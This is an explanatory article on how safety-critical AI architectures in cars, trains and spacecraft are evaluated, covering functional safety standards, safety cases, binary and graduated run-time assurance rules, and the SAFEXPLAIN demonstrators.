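# How safety-critical AI architectures are evaluated in cars, trains and spacecraft

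## What is being evaluated, and what counts as evidence

A safety-critical AI architecture is a learned component together with the monitors, decision rules, fallbacks and computing platform that limit the harm its errors can do. The learned component is usually a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Engineers use neural networks in cars, trains and spacecraft because they do some jobs far better than hand-written programs, especially recognising things in camera images. But even a good network makes mistakes more often than anyone would accept from a brake or a railway signal, so the architecture needs the other components.

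Engineers evaluate a safety-critical AI architecture in two main ways. In an integration demonstration, they assemble it, run it on its target platform and check that it responds as designed in chosen scenarios. In a comparison, they measure it under the same conditions as a comparative baseline, which can be the same system without one of its parts, a conventional system or a human operator. An architecture can do well in a demonstration and still perform worse than the baseline, so it matters which kind of evaluation a published result comes from.

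### From camera to brake

A vehicle might have an obstacle detector that uses a forward camera and can trigger braking. The camera delivers, say, ten images a second. Software corrects each image for exposure and lens distortion and passes it to a neural network, which outputs a list of boxes, each with a label (person, car, fallen tree) and a rough confidence score. A tracking step links the boxes across successive images and estimates how far away each object is and how fast the gap is closing. Planning software compares that distance with the vehicle's stopping distance and sends a command to the brakes if the margin is too small.

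*Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same chain for a self-driving car that uses lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The stages are raw data processing, perception, localisation, prediction, planning and control. All of them run under strict time limits, so a correct detection that reaches the brakes late is also a failure.

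How early a system must detect a hazard depends on how quickly the vehicle can stop. Stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, so at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) a car that brakes at 6 m/s² stops in about 33 metres, while a train that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 200. A network that recognises people reliably up to 80 metres away may be good enough for the car, but the train could not stop in time. Accuracy figures for the network alone are therefore weak evidence that a vehicle is safe.

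Other parts of the system deal with the network's errors. A monitor checks at run time whether the AI's input, output or effect on the system can be trusted. In the example, it might check that images arrive on time, that dirt has not covered the lens, and that the boxes do not move in ways no physical object could. A decision rule turns the monitor's result into an action. If the AI can no longer be trusted, the system switches to a fallback, a simpler behaviour such as braking on a radar signal or slowing to a crawl. The fallback should end in a safe state, a condition the system can hold without unacceptable risk. For a train, that is usually standstill. For a car, it can be standstill on the hard shoulder but not in the fast lane. A spacecraft cannot stop, so it may have to enter a safe parking orbit.

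Safety governance, in the narrow engineering sense, is the run-time rule that sets how much authority the AI component keeps. A binary rule either lets the AI act freely or replaces it with the fallback. A graduated rule adds intermediate responses, such as a warning, a lower speed or a partly corrected command.

The detector can miss an obstacle or report one that does not exist. A false report makes the vehicle brake hard unnecessarily, and the driver behind may run into it. The safety rule can cause the same problem by intervening when there is no hazard. Engineers call this a false intervention, and nearly every serious comparison of safety rules includes it.

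### Hazards, integrity levels and the safety case

Most of the vocabulary for judging such a system comes from functional safety, the part of a system's overall safety that depends on its electronics and software performing their protective functions. A hazard is a potential source of harm. The vehicle in the example has at least two hazards, failing to brake for an obstacle and braking hard without one. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and a safe system as one whose risk is below the level that society tolerates in that context. No system is absolutely safe, and the tolerable level of risk differs between an airliner and a military aircraft of the same type.

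A safety function is something the system must do to keep a risk tolerable, such as "brake when an obstacle lies within stopping distance". Engineers assign each safety function an integrity level, which sets how rigorous its development and evidence must be. Industry and rail use safety integrity levels (SIL 1 to SIL 4), and car makers use automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL A to ASIL D). The National Academies suggest traffic lights as an example of SIL 1 and fly-by-wire flight controls as an example of SIL 4.

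*Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, by Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, gives the dangerous failure rate required at the top grades as around one per billion hours of operation, or one in about 114,000 years. It compares this with the 99% accuracy considered excellent in ordinary AI work. At ten images a second and 99% accuracy, the detector gets 360 of its 36,000 images wrong every hour. Most of those errors do no harm, because the tracking step discards a box that appears in a single image. Errors also tend to come in runs, since the same glare or odd silhouette affects successive images, so 360 wrong images an hour does not translate directly into a rate of dangerous failures. Still, 360 an hour is eleven orders of magnitude more than one per billion hours. Tracking alone seems unlikely to close that gap, so the monitors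 and fallbacks have to account for the rest.

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. For the detector, these might be motorways in daylight and dry weather, at up to 100 km/h. Evidence from inside the domain does not show that the system works in fog or on a village street, so the vehicle must also detect when it has left the domain. The National Academies point out that if it does this with a camera and a second network, that network also makes errors, and the boundary on which the whole safety argument depends becomes unreliable.

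*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context of operation. A safety case has three layers. The first is a claim, for example that a detector is acceptably safe on motorways in daylight. The second is an argument explaining why certain facts would establish that claim. The third is the evidence for those facts, such as test results, analyses and service records.

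### Why the usual software checks do not carry over

Conventional software assurance relies on a chain that an inspector can follow. Someone writes a requirement, a designer assigns it to a component, a programmer implements it in identifiable lines of code, a colleague reviews those lines and a tester runs them. *EN 50716* (2023), the railway software standard from the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC), makes traceability along this chain mandatory at SIL 3 and SIL 4 and highly recommends it at the lower grades. From SIL 1 upwards, developers must also measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests have exercised. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, they must measure more than whether every statement has run. Accepted options include measuring whether the tests have taken every branch and tried the compound conditions, or measuring coverage of the complete paths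 through the program.

CENELEC acknowledges that no known method, including these checks, can prove that reasonably complex safety software is free of faults. The checks still inspire confidence because a fault in ordinary code is somewhere in the text, where a careful reader or a well-chosen test has a fair chance of finding it.

A trained network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers adjusted during training, and no group of them corresponds to the requirement "detect a pedestrian". Reviewers can read the program that runs the network, but they will learn nothing about pedestrians from it. Code coverage is even less useful as evidence. The program multiplies inputs by stored numbers, adds the products, applies a simple function and repeats, with almost no branches, so a single picture of an empty road can exercise nearly every line without showing how the network will handle the next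 image.

The trouble starts with the requirement itself. As the National Academies observe, it is unclear how anyone would specify formally that there is a car in an image. In practice the training data act as the specification, and they are always incomplete. The committee lists what can go wrong as a result:

- The data may leave out parts of the operational design domain.
- Training favours common cases at the expense of rare ones, and in safety work the rare ones are often those that matter.
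- The people who draw boxes around objects in the training images miss some and mislabel others.
- The network may latch on to the wrong cue. One system for telling bears from dogs turned out to rely on snow in the background.

None of these is a programming error, so even a perfect code review would miss them. Formal proofs exist for some narrow kinds of disturbance to an image, but the National Academies judge that the methods do not scale to large networks. The remaining options are testing before the system is used and monitoring at run time to catch what the tests missed. The tests need to measure error rates and coverage of the operational domain, rather than coverage of the code, and check for false cues like the snow.

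In its table of software architecture techniques for railways, CENELEC marks artificial intelligence and machine learning as "not recommended" at every grade from SIL 1 to SIL 4. It recommends the safety bag, an independent monitor that keeps the main computer from doing anything unsafe, at all four grades. At SIL 3 and SIL 4 it also highly recommends graceful degradation, which means giving up less important functions to keep the vital ones. On a train, the table therefore supports using the detector's monitor and a staged fallback in a safety function, but not the network at the centre. A draft amendment, CENELEC's *EN 50716:2023/prA1:2026* (2026), will clear up misunderstandings about these provisions, for instance by clarifying that the table does not strictly apply to support tools. It will leave the recommendation unchanged because the drafters consider standards for verifying AI in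 railways to be still at an early stage.

### The standards in three sectors

The safety standards for cars and trains derive from IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues note that the space and aviation standards do not use IEC 61508 as their reference, though they also address the risk from failures in safety functions. European space projects follow the standards of the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS).

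For cars, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) separates hazards by cause. ISO 26262 covers only hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as when a wire to the camera breaks and the vehicle fails to brake. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers hazards that arise because a function's specification or performance falls short, such as when low sun washes a pedestrian out of the image even though every part works as built. Many of a network's characteristic errors are of this second kind. The standard's scope explicitly includes emergency intervention systems such as the braking detector. ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) deals with AI elements directly and covers shortcomings in their output as well as systematic errors and random hardware errors. It is a publicly available specification, which has less formal standing than a full international standard.

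| Sector | Standard and edition | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | ISO 26262:2018 | Hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems |
| Cars | ISO 21448:2022 | Hazards from functions that fall short without any fault, including foreseeable misuse |
| Cars | ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Safety risks from AI elements in road vehicles |
| Rail | EN 50126-1:2017 and EN 50126-2:2017 | The overall process for reliability, availability, maintainability and safety |
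| Rail | EN 50129:2018 | Safety-related electronic systems for signalling |
| Rail | EN 50716:2023 | Software for signalling and for rolling stock |
| Space | ECSS-Q-ST-40, ECSS-Q-ST-80 and ECSS-E-ST-40 | System safety, software product assurance and software engineering |

Many of these standards are changing. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still current, with its vocabulary part published in December of that year (ISO, 2018), but a third edition has reached the draft stage. ISO has registered a second edition of ISO 21448 as a project, and ISO/PAS 8800 is also due for revision. In rail, EN 50716 replaced both the software standard EN 50128, which much of the literature still cites, and its rolling stock counterpart, EN 50657. The deadline for withdrawing conflicting national standards passed on 30 October 2026. Outside Europe, the same family of railway standards has different numbers.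 IEC (2025) lists IEC 62278, IEC 62279 and IEC 62425 as the railway equivalent of IEC 61508.

### "It does what it should" and "it is safer"

A team that has followed the right standard must still argue that its system is safe, and the form of that argument determines what evidence the team needs. Lee and colleagues distinguish several forms. In a demonstrative argument, the team shows that the system's layers and safeguards together meet the criteria set for them. In a comparative argument, the team shows that the system is no worse than some reference on defined measures of safety, for example that it misclassifies no more often than a human, at 95% confidence.

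The obstacle detector shows how much the two can differ. Suppose its designers set three requirements. The vehicle must stop short of the obstacle in 200 staged encounters on a test track. The monitor must raise an alarm within 0.2 seconds of the camera going dark. The fallback must then bring the vehicle to a safe state. The system passes every test, and the demonstrative argument holds.

Suppose that one fleet with the new detector and another with an older radar-based braking system each drive ten million kilometres on the same roads. The new fleet hits obstacles 30 times and the radar fleet 40 times. But the new system also brakes for shadows and overhead signs, and following drivers run into the new fleet 60 times, compared with 10 times for the radar fleet. In total, the new fleet has 90 collisions and the radar fleet has 50. The new system violates no requirement, because none covers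 needless braking on an open road.

Even that verdict depends on the choice of measure. If the rear-end collisions only dented bumpers and the obstacles were all people, a comparison that weighed severity as well as frequency could favour the new system. The opposite mismatch is also possible, since a detector can beat a poor predecessor and still miss its own braking requirement. The value of beating a baseline depends on how good the baseline is, and Lee and colleagues found this to be a common weakness. In the 112 studies they reviewed, which covered AI of all kinds and not only in vehicles, comparative claims often didn't specify whether the baseline had been shown to be safe, or how much worse than the baseline would be unacceptable.

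Comparative arguments are also rarer. In the same review, nearly forty studies make an explicitly demonstrative argument and nine make an explicitly comparative one, probably in part because comparisons take more resources. A team can make a demonstration with one system and a list of requirements, but a comparison requires a second system, the same conditions for both, and enough operating hours for rare accidents to appear in the data.

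## How binary and graduated safety rules work

Most safety rules for AI controllers are forms of run-time assurance, which checks a controller's commands while the system operates and changes or replaces them if necessary. The AI proposes a command, such as an acceleration or a steering angle, and the rule determines what reaches the brakes, motors or thrusters. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) points out that such a rule works the same way whatever produced the command, so engineers can retrain the network without verifying the rule again. The rules differ in what they do with a command that fails the check.

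### The switch

The standard binary rule is a switch, which engineers call the Simplex architecture. Its inputs are the current state of the system (position, speed and so on) and the AI's command. A model predicts the state that would follow if the command went through. If the predicted state lies in the safe set, the switch passes the command unchanged. Otherwise it sends a backup command from a simpler, verified controller:

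u = u_AI, if F(x, u_AI) ∈ S

u = u_B, otherwise

Here x is the current state, u_AI the AI's command, u_B the backup command, F the model that predicts the next state, S the safe set and u the command that reaches the actuators.

The safe set contains only states from which the backup controller can still prevent a safety violation, so it excludes some states in which no violation has happened yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall, but no command can prevent the crash.

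The car in the earlier example brakes at 6 m/s² and needs 33.3 metres to stop from 20 m/s. Ten times a second, the switch either passes the AI's command unchanged or applies full braking. In this case, the AI's command is to hold speed towards an obstacle. At 37 metres, one more step would leave 35 metres, which is enough to stop, so the switch passes the command. At 35 metres, one more step would leave 33 metres, which is too little, so the switch applies full braking.

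Engineers can calculate the safe set in advance, or the system can simulate the backup manoeuvre from each predicted state and check that it ends safely. The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) repeatedly simulates one fixed manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up, and flies it when the predicted path would enter a buffer above the terrain. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The rule would be the same if the main controller were a neural network instead of a human pilot.

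A switch can flicker between the AI and the backup. In the car example, full braking keeps the spare distance at 1.7 metres while the speed falls. At about 16 m/s, that distance is again enough for a tenth of a second at constant speed, so the switch accepts the AI's command and releases the brakes for one step before applying them again. Designers can prevent this by latching the switch, so that the backup keeps control until a separate release condition holds. Auto GCAS, for example, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

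The safe set also depends on the accuracy of the model used to calculate it. If the real brakes are weaker than the modelled ones, the switch acts too late. Engineers can shrink the safe set to allow for this, but the switch then acts too early and too often. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a less cautious method for a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its path. The researchers calculate safe regions in advance for different path curvatures and several backup controllers, and the robot combines the relevant ones as it drives. The check takes 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst.

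Camera-based systems have a more serious problem, because the check assumes the state x is correct. If the network misses a pedestrian, x describes an empty road and the check approves every command to drive on. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* that no gate of this kind can avoid this problem. If an empty road and a road with a pedestrian produce identical sensor readings, a gate that lets the vehicle proceed 90% of the time on the empty road must also let it proceed at least 90% of the time towards the pedestrian. Preventing this requires a sensor whose readings differ between the two cases.

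Wan and colleagues also describe how a gate can fail when an AI planner submits a new proposal after each rejection, as some do. If the gate wrongly accepts 5% of dangerous proposals, and its errors are independent, it has about a 40% chance of accepting at least one of ten such proposals. They propose certifying a whole set of permitted commands at once, with a single error probability for the set.

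### The optimisation filter

An optimisation filter takes the same inputs as the switch but doesn't discard a bad command. It looks for the permitted command closest to the one the AI wanted:

minimise ‖u − u_AI‖² over all u in U

subject to ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The second line is the barrier constraint. The symbols mean the following:

- U is the set of commands that the actuators can carry out.
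- ‖u − u_AI‖² is the squared distance between the command sent and the command the AI proposed.
- h(x) measures the safety margin. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside.
- ḣ(x, u) is the rate at which that margin changes under the command u.
- α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, which sets how fast the margin may shrink. The simplest choice is a constant k times h.

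Under the constraint, the safety margin h may shrink quickly when the system is well inside the safe set. The permitted rate falls as the margin does, and at the boundary, where h is zero, no further loss of margin is allowed.

For the car, h can be the spare distance, meaning the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance. With α(h) = kh, the constraint becomes an upper limit on acceleration, 6 × (kh/v − 1) m/s², where v is the speed. At 20 m/s the limits are:

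| Distance to obstacle | Spare distance h | Limit with k = 1 per second | Limit with k = 4 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 m | 40 m | No practical limit | No practical limit |
| 53 m | 20 m | 0 (hold speed) | No practical limit |
| 43 m | 10 m | −3 m/s² (half braking) | No practical limit |
| 38 m | 5 m | −4.5 m/s² | 0 (hold speed) |
| 33 m | 0 m | −6 m/s² (full braking) | −6 m/s² (full braking) |

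The choice of α determines how gradual the filter is. If the AI commands a constant speed, the filter with k = 1 starts to brake gently at 53 metres. With k = 4 it starts at 38 metres and has to brake much more sharply, which is close to what the switch does at 35 metres.

Hobbs and colleagues say that a filter's smooth output eliminates chattering, the rapid back-and-forth switching of a simple switch. Jäger and colleagues list chattering as one of the filter's main weaknesses, because small fluctuations near the boundary can turn the constraint on and off repeatedly. Both can be right, because the output is smooth if the filter receives the exact state, but real sensors are noisy and a steep α amplifies the noise. In the car example, an error of one metre in the measured distance changes the acceleration limit by 0.3 m/s² with k = 1 and by 1.2 m/s² with k = 4.

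The filter can also fail to produce an answer if several constraints conflict or the calculation overruns its time slot. The calculation is easy when the command enters the equations of motion linearly, but Jäger and colleagues note that for other systems it is hard to guarantee a solution in time. Finding a valid h for a complicated vehicle is also difficult. Hobbs and colleagues advise keeping a backup controller for cases with no solution, so a practical filter usually includes a switch to one.

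### The ladder of levels

A graduated rule, or ladder, restricts the system in fixed steps. Railways have long used one in their braking curves, which trigger a warning before the emergency brake. The input is usually a score from one or more monitors, and the output is a level of authority, meaning how much the system is allowed to do, instead of a single command. For the obstacle detector, the score might run from 0 to 1 and combine image quality, timing and agreement with a radar. The vehicle warns its operator when the score falls below 0.80, slows down below 0.60 and stops below 0.40.

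Chattering is a particular risk here because a score can hover around a threshold for a long time. The usual fix is hysteresis, using separate thresholds for leaving a level and returning to it. The trace below shows one reading per second. With a single threshold, the vehicle slows down when the score falls below 0.60 and resumes its speed when the score is 0.60 or above. With hysteresis, it still slows down below 0.60 but resumes its speed only above 0.70.

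| Second | Score | Single threshold | Hysteresis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | Warning only | Warning only |
| 2 | 0.61 | Warning only | Warning only |
| 3 | 0.59 | Lower speed | Lower speed |
| 4 | 0.62 | Warning only | Lower speed |
| 5 | 0.58 | Lower speed | Lower speed |
| 6 | 0.61 | Warning only | Lower speed |
| 7 | 0.57 | Lower speed | Lower speed |
| 8 | 0.63 | Warning only | Lower speed |
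| 9 | 0.59 | Lower speed | Lower speed |
| 10 | 0.64 | Warning only | Lower speed |
| 11 | 0.72 | Warning only | Warning only |
| 12 | 0.74 | Warning only | Warning only |

The system changes level eight times in twelve seconds with the single threshold and twice with hysteresis, but hysteresis doubles the time at reduced speed from four seconds to eight. The gap between the thresholds has to be wider than the noise in the score, or the chattering comes back.

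A dwell time, the minimum time the system must spend in a level before it may move up, also reduces the number of changes. A three-second dwell time with the single threshold would cut the eight changes to four. The dwell time should delay only moves towards more authority, since a vehicle that needs to stop cannot wait for a timer.

Jäger and colleagues apply the same idea to their switch. The robot returns control to the AI only when it is well inside the region where the backup controller is stable, within a set fraction of the distance to the edge. They argue that this makes a fixed dwell time unnecessary. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal from the company Wybe Labs for robots in workplaces and hospitals, uses a stronger asymmetry, in which confirmed evidence of drift automatically reduces a robot's authority but only a human review can expand it.

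A ladder typically fails because its score doesn't track the hazard. The average of several monitors can stay high while one of them detects something disastrous. Eide and Holt therefore let a collision, an excessive force or a sudden exit from the operational design domain bypass the combined score and start the shutdown sequence directly. Otherwise, the system could issue only a warning when it needs to brake.

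### Degrading the detector instead of the command

A graduated rule can also act before there is any command to check. *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (Kees, Hoemann and colleagues, 2026), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), applies one to a pedestrian detector. Software normally discards any detection whose confidence score is below a fixed threshold. The DLR team lowers the threshold as image quality falls, so the vehicle reacts to weaker evidence of a person.

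To rate an image, the system computes twelve properties such as brightness, contrast and sharpness. A small network then estimates how typical that combination is of the training images and outputs a log-likelihood L, which is high for familiar image quality. The confidence threshold follows from it:

threshold = ½ tanh(0.15 × (L − 33)) + ½, with a maximum of 0.7

An image with L above about 36 gets the normal threshold of 0.7. The threshold falls to 0.5 at L = 33, 0.18 at L = 28 and 0.05 at L = 23. At 0.05, almost anything that resembles a pedestrian passes.

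On a large set of American driving images, the rule raised one detector's average recall, the share of pedestrians it found in each image, from 0.428 to 0.474. Average precision, the share of its detections that were real, fell from 0.996 to 0.984. With a second detector, recall rose from 0.605 to 0.627 and precision fell from 0.366 to 0.349.

The gain in recall does not show that adapting to image quality works better than using a lower fixed threshold. The rule can only lower the threshold, so it could hardly have reduced recall, and it was compared with a fixed threshold of 0.7. A lower fixed threshold would also have found more pedestrians. The first detector still missed more than half the pedestrians in an average image. Kees and colleagues also acknowledge that this otherwise gradual rule would keep the vehicle permanently stopped if the image were completely corrupted, because the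 system would always report a pedestrian.

### Blending two controllers

Another way to avoid an abrupt switch is to mix the AI's command with the backup command. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, use a weighted average:

u = (1 − λ) u_AI + λ u_B

The weight λ is the backup's share of the command. It is 0 when the system is well inside the safe set and rises to 1 at the boundary. A larger sharpness parameter p makes it rise later. When half the safety margin is left, the backup's share is 38% with p = 1 and 8% with p = 5.

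Cao and colleagues tested the method, called AutoSafe, on four simulated control tasks while the AI was still learning. On a quadrotor drone, AutoSafe achieved a task score of 741 with no safety violations. A Simplex switch scored 18 with 50 violations, and a barrier filter scored 132 with 877. The switch scored slightly better than AutoSafe at regulating blood glucose, and neither had any violations. Figures are averages over five runs.

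Much of blending's advantage in the drone result probably comes from learning. When a switch replaces an action, the AI learns little about how to avoid the next intervention, whereas blending preserves the signal it needs to learn this. A network that no longer learns after deployment would not benefit in this way. The violations are also a reminder that the mathematical guarantees behind switches and barrier filters hold only to the extent that their models and assumptions do.

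Jäger and colleagues object that blended control is hard to certify because two sensible commands can cancel each other out. If the AI steers left around an obstacle and the backup steers right, an equal mixture sends the vehicle straight into it. Cao and colleagues show that a mixture of two commands within the actuators' limits stays within those limits, but this doesn't guarantee that the mixed command is safe.

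AutoSafe raises a further difficulty for a safety case because training the AI also adjusts part of the rule that is supposed to limit it. AutoSafe learns the sharpness p together with the rest of the AI to improve task performance. When the task conflicted more with the backup's behaviour, p rose and the backup got less weight at the same safety margin. The final protection is still fixed, because λ goes straight to 1 when the monitor detects an imminent violation.

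### Gradual strength, binary timing

Cao and colleagues argue that most safety filters, including those based on optimisation, use a "binary intervention logic", in which the AI's command passes unchanged while the constraint is satisfied and the filter intervenes once it is not. This describes the timing fairly but understates how much the filter and the switch differ in strength. In the car example, the filter's first correction is close to zero, while the switch's is full braking, a difference a passenger would notice.

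The label "graduated" can be just as misleading for a ladder. In Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, an AI proposes up to 16 short sequences of actions and a fixed set of checks removes every unsafe one. If none is left, the robot turns to a four-step fallback ladder:

1. It makes a safe stop.
2. It reverses to the last position from which it had a permitted action.
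3. It plans again with more candidates and a shorter horizon.
4. It calls a human operator.

The trigger is binary, and the most drastic restriction on movement comes first. The ladder's steps differ in how much effort it takes to start moving again. The ladder could shorten interruptions, but it would not make the first intervention milder.

Zhong and colleagues say developers must report how often a robot uses each step alongside its collision rate, because a robot that constantly stops will rarely hit anything. In their simulated experiments, a robot that chose at random among the actions that passed the checks collided in 7% of episodes, compared with 9% for one that used the AI's ranking without the checks. But the first robot completed only 31% of its tasks and got stuck in 22% of episodes.

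### Withdrawing authority and stopping safely

Taking authority away from an AI does not by itself make the system safe. In *ARC-2*, Eide and Holt give the example of a robot moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair. If the robot loses its authorisation halfway and stops, the stop may cause the injury the rule was meant to prevent.

The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three ways of stopping. A category 0 stop removes power immediately, category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt before removing power, and category 2 halts it under control and leaves the power on. Eide and Holt treat the choice as a risk assessment in its own right and propose a sequence:

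1. The robot loses its full authorisation and enters a restricted operating mode.
2. It reduces its speed and autonomy to the minimum that the current task requires.
3. It continues to a safe intermediate state, such as one in which the patient has full support.
4. It asks a qualified operator to take over.
5. If nobody does so in time, it makes a category 1 or category 2 stop.
6. If it breaches a hard limit, such as a maximum force, it may have to cut power at once, whatever it is doing.

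The third step is the difficult part. The robot must finish a delicate movement even though it has just lost its authorisation because something is wrong. This is reasonable only if the restricted mode does not depend on whatever has failed. Eide and Holt give no time limits for the steps and have not tested the sequence.

A binary rule can handle the same situation. The rule determines which controller has authority, and the fallback determines how the machine moves afterwards, so it can switch immediately to a backup controller that lowers the patient gently. A graduated rule with five levels of authority does not help if its last level cuts power at the wrong moment.

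### The case for each rule

The strongest argument for a binary rule is that engineers can check it thoroughly. It has two states and two transitions, and it is always clear which controller is in charge. The four-level ladder for the obstacle detector has six transitions between neighbouring levels, each with its own threshold, plus direct jumps to a stop from the two upper levels. Engineers must justify every threshold and dwell time, and test what happens when two monitors disagree. Standards have also covered switches for longer than other kinds of filter. Hobbs and colleagues report that the first standard for run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft, from the standards body ASTM, was based on the Simplex architecture, and that a second edition allowed for other filters.

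The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, because pilots could turn the system off. One pilot said that a single false fly-up, an automatic climb with no collision imminent, would probably make pilots do so. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from this that an intervention would not be a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. This favours acting late and decisively, at least when an alert human normally flies the aircraft. But the student pilot in 2016 heard two spoken warnings before the automatic recovery, so the overall response still came in stages.

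When hazards are rare, even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms, which is an argument for a graduated rule. Suppose a hazard is present in one of every 10,000 checks, and a monitor detects 99% of hazards but raises a false alarm in 1% of the other checks. In a million checks, it will raise 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. An emergency stop for every alarm would make the service unusable, while a warning or a slight reduction in speed might be tolerable. Eide and Holt similarly argue that drift alarms that are usually wrong should trigger responses that cause little disruption.

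Mild responses can also improve safety a lot. A train that slows from 20 to 14 m/s cuts its stopping distance from 200 metres to 98. If fog halves the range at which the detector is reliable, slowing down can bring the stopping distance back within that range. Under a binary rule, the train's system could only carry on as normal or take the detector out of service.

An intermediate level is worth having only if it is safer than the level above it. A car that slows to 60 km/h on a motorway has a shorter stopping distance but is more likely to be hit from behind. A vehicle can also spend hours at a reduced level that its designers meant for minutes, and operators may come to treat warnings as normal. A graduated rule does not by itself prevent these problems, so each intermediate level needs its own safety evidence.

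A binary rule seems the better starting point for a system with a single, well-understood hazard and a backup that works from any permitted state. A graduated rule is attractive when false alarms are common, stopping is costly or dangerous, and performance declines gradually, as a camera's does in fog. Many systems will need both, with gradual restrictions well inside the safe set and a simple switch at its edge, as in AutoSafe.

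### Permission that grows with a service record

"Graduated" has a second use, for permission to operate that an organisation extends as a system builds up a service record. This works over weeks and months instead of fractions of a second. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, the framework that *ARC-2* extends, propose that each permission should cover one robot, one type of task and one site. For a robot that works near people in an institution such as a hospital, with conditional autonomy, moving from provisional to earned permission would require:

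- at least 400 hours of supervised operation
- no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours because of the robot's behaviour
- at least 98% on a measure of whether the robot follows its fallback procedure
- no unresolved incident involving a minor injury, a near miss or anything worse

Eide and Holt describe these values as proposals and "not empirically validated optima". The event counts are also too small to estimate a robot's intervention rate precisely. A robot with one intervention in 400 hours meets the limit of 0.25 per 100 hours, but its true rate could still be about 1.2 per 100 hours at 95% confidence, nearly five times the limit.

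## Integration demonstrations: assembling the system and injecting faults

Before a robot or vehicle can build up a service record, its sensors, network, monitors and fallback have to work together on the computer that will control it. Engineers test this with an integration demonstration. They first set the requirements and success criteria, move the software to the target computer, and write software to stand in for any equipment they don't have. Then they run chosen scenarios, inject faults, log how quickly the system detects and responds to the faults, and compare the results with the criteria.

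The EU-funded project SAFEXPLAIN built demonstrators of this kind for a car, a train and a spacecraft between October 2022 and September 2025. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) coordinated the consortium. The other members were the research institutes IKERLAN and RISE, the space software company AIKO, the mapping company NavInfo Europe, and the functional safety specialist exida Development.

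### How the SAFEXPLAIN architecture works

The partners designed safety architectures, which they call safety patterns, for three degrees of reliance on AI. In CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, which covers the first 18 months and appears on the European Commission's portal for research results, they link these degrees to the integrity level that the AI software must reach. For the obstacle detector in a car, the three degrees might look like this:

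- **The AI informs.** A radar decides when to brake, and the network only shows the driver where it has found a person. If the network misses someone, the car still brakes as well as it did without the network, though the driver may have come to rely on the display.
- **The AI intervenes.** The network can request braking in addition to the radar, and a component with written rules decides what to do with the request. A missed person is dangerous if the radar misses them too, and a false detection can make the car brake for nothing.
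- **The AI implements the safety function.** Only the network looks for people. If it misses one, the car does not brake unless a monitor notices that something is wrong.

A supervision component checks whether the network's predictions can be trusted, and a decision function combines them with other information. Diagnostics check for faults such as late images or a failed sensor, and a safety control component determines whether the operation can continue.

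The partners identified three reasons to distrust a prediction, and each needs its own check. The input may differ from the training data, as when a dog appears in front of a system that has only learned to identify people. The model may be unreliable even on familiar input. The image may also contain too little information, for example because one object partly hides another. A monitor that detects only unfamiliar images would miss the second and third problems.

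The project also produced software that runs AI models redundantly. Two identical copies of a network can reveal a hardware error, because a fault in one copy makes their outputs differ, but both copies make the same mistake when given the same misleading image. The software described in BSC's *Safexplain* therefore adds diversity between the copies, so that a random hardware fault or a single misprediction is less likely to cause a failure.

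These components run on middleware, a layer of software between the operating system and the application. SAFEXPLAIN (2025) released it with a small demonstrator called the Core Demo. The middleware builds on ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), which passes messages between programs called nodes. The middleware's managers start the nodes consistently, track their state and check their health. The target computer was NVIDIA's Orin, which combines ordinary processor cores with a graphics processor for neural networks and is small enough to fit in a vehicle.

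The Core Demo shows how the components fit together. BSC told the news site insideHPC (*BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project*, 2025) that developers can replace the inference, supervision and diagnostic blocks to suit different applications. The demo illustrates a pattern in which the AI influences decisions without making them alone. Its space version covers docking, its car version assisted braking, and its rail version anomaly detection in signalling or on-board diagnostics. The full rail demonstrator instead covers obstacle detection.

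### Requirements and success criteria

A demonstration can show more when its criteria are measurable. Testers can check the earlier requirement that the system raise an alarm within 0.2 seconds of the camera going dark, but "The car shall respond safely to camera failure" gives them nothing to measure. Setting the limit before the test also prevents anyone from relaxing it after seeing the results.

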